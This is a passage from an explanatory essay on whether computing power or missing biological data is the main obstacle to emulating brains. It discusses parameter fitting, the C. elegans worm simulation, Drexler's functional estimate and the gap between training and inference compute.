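The map does not include most of the parameters in the equations. Electron microscope images show little about which ion channels a cell has or how strong its synapses are. Recordings of activity could help, but Zanichelli and colleagues point out that many different sets of parameters often fit the same passive recordings, and that data on both structure and activity from the same animal are very rare. Mapping destroys the brain, so researchers have to make all the recordings first.

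The FLOP/s estimates also leave out the computation needed for fitting. Hay and colleagues needed at least two days on hundreds of processor cores to fit one cell. Even at 100 cores for two days per cell, fitting 86 billion neurons separately would occupy all of LineShine's 13.8 million cores for about 3,400 years. Gradient methods would shorten this, but modellers would probably still have to fit each cell type once and use the result for every cell of that type, which would lose some of the differences between individual brains.

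Because brain activity is chaotic, researchers would have to run a finished model many times, compare the runs with the recordings, and adjust the model when they differ. A hundred one-minute runs would take about eight days at the Digital Brain's speed, or more than eight years for a detailed human brain model that takes 12 hours to simulate one second.

### A worm with 302 neurons

The worm *C. elegans* is the clearest case where computing power was not the obstacle. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and researchers published a map of them in 1986, after more than a dozen years of work. Yet Carlsmith reports that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

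Simulating the worm's neurons takes little computation by any of the estimates above. If each neuron needed as much arithmetic as a detailed mouse neuron, the total would be about 8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than half the rated speed of one A100 graphics processor. Real programs run below the rated speed. At the speed Deistler and colleagues measured, one A100 could simulate 302 detailed neurons at about a sixteenth of natural speed, and a small cluster could simulate them in real time.

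The worm's wiring map does not show how each neuron responds or how its synapses affect other cells, and researchers lacked that data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models based on the worm's wiring and connected to a simulated body now reproduce specific behaviours. They also describe proposals to work out each neuron's responses systematically by using light to switch cells on and off. They recommend collecting activity, structure and molecular data from the same individual worms, zebrafish larvae and fruit flies to find out which details an emulation needs before anyone attempts a mammal.

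Enough FLOP/s have long been available to simulate the worm, but a simulation that takes little compute is still unfinished. This suggests that FLOP/s are not the main obstacle to such a simulation. The worm is an imperfect guide to the human brain, though, which needs a great deal of computing power as well as data.

### Matching the brain's abilities

The most direct evidence about the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities comes from programs that already do some of the same tasks. The engineer Eric Drexler compared AI systems for narrow tasks, such as recognising speech, with the parts of the brain that do similar things. According to AI Impacts, he concluded that the brain's basic functional capacity is less than 10^15 FLOP/s. His method requires an estimate of what share of the brain a given task occupies, which is uncertain, but it doesn't require knowing how a neuron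 works.

In 2020, Carlsmith's examples of tasks for a future computer included solving a complex software problem within an hour and getting a perfect score on the Putnam, a very difficult undergraduate mathematics competition. AI systems in 2026 do expert-level work of this kind with units about as simple as those in the first row of his table, which is strong evidence that such tasks do not require complicated neurons.

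A FLOP/s figure for running such a system does not include the computation needed to create it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a network that takes about 10^10 FLOPs to classify one image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A machine with 10^15 FLOP/s could therefore be fast enough to run a program with a brain's abilities but far too slow to train one.

The success of simple units is weak evidence of how much computation it takes to simulate a brain. Engineers can replace one type of unit with another because they then retrain the network, which adjusts its weights to the new units. If they replaced the units in a trained network without changing its weights, it would usually stop working properly. A copy of a particular brain has the same problem, because the brain's synapses developed together with its neurons. Retraining the synapses to suit simpler neurons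 would change the brain that the modellers set out to copy.
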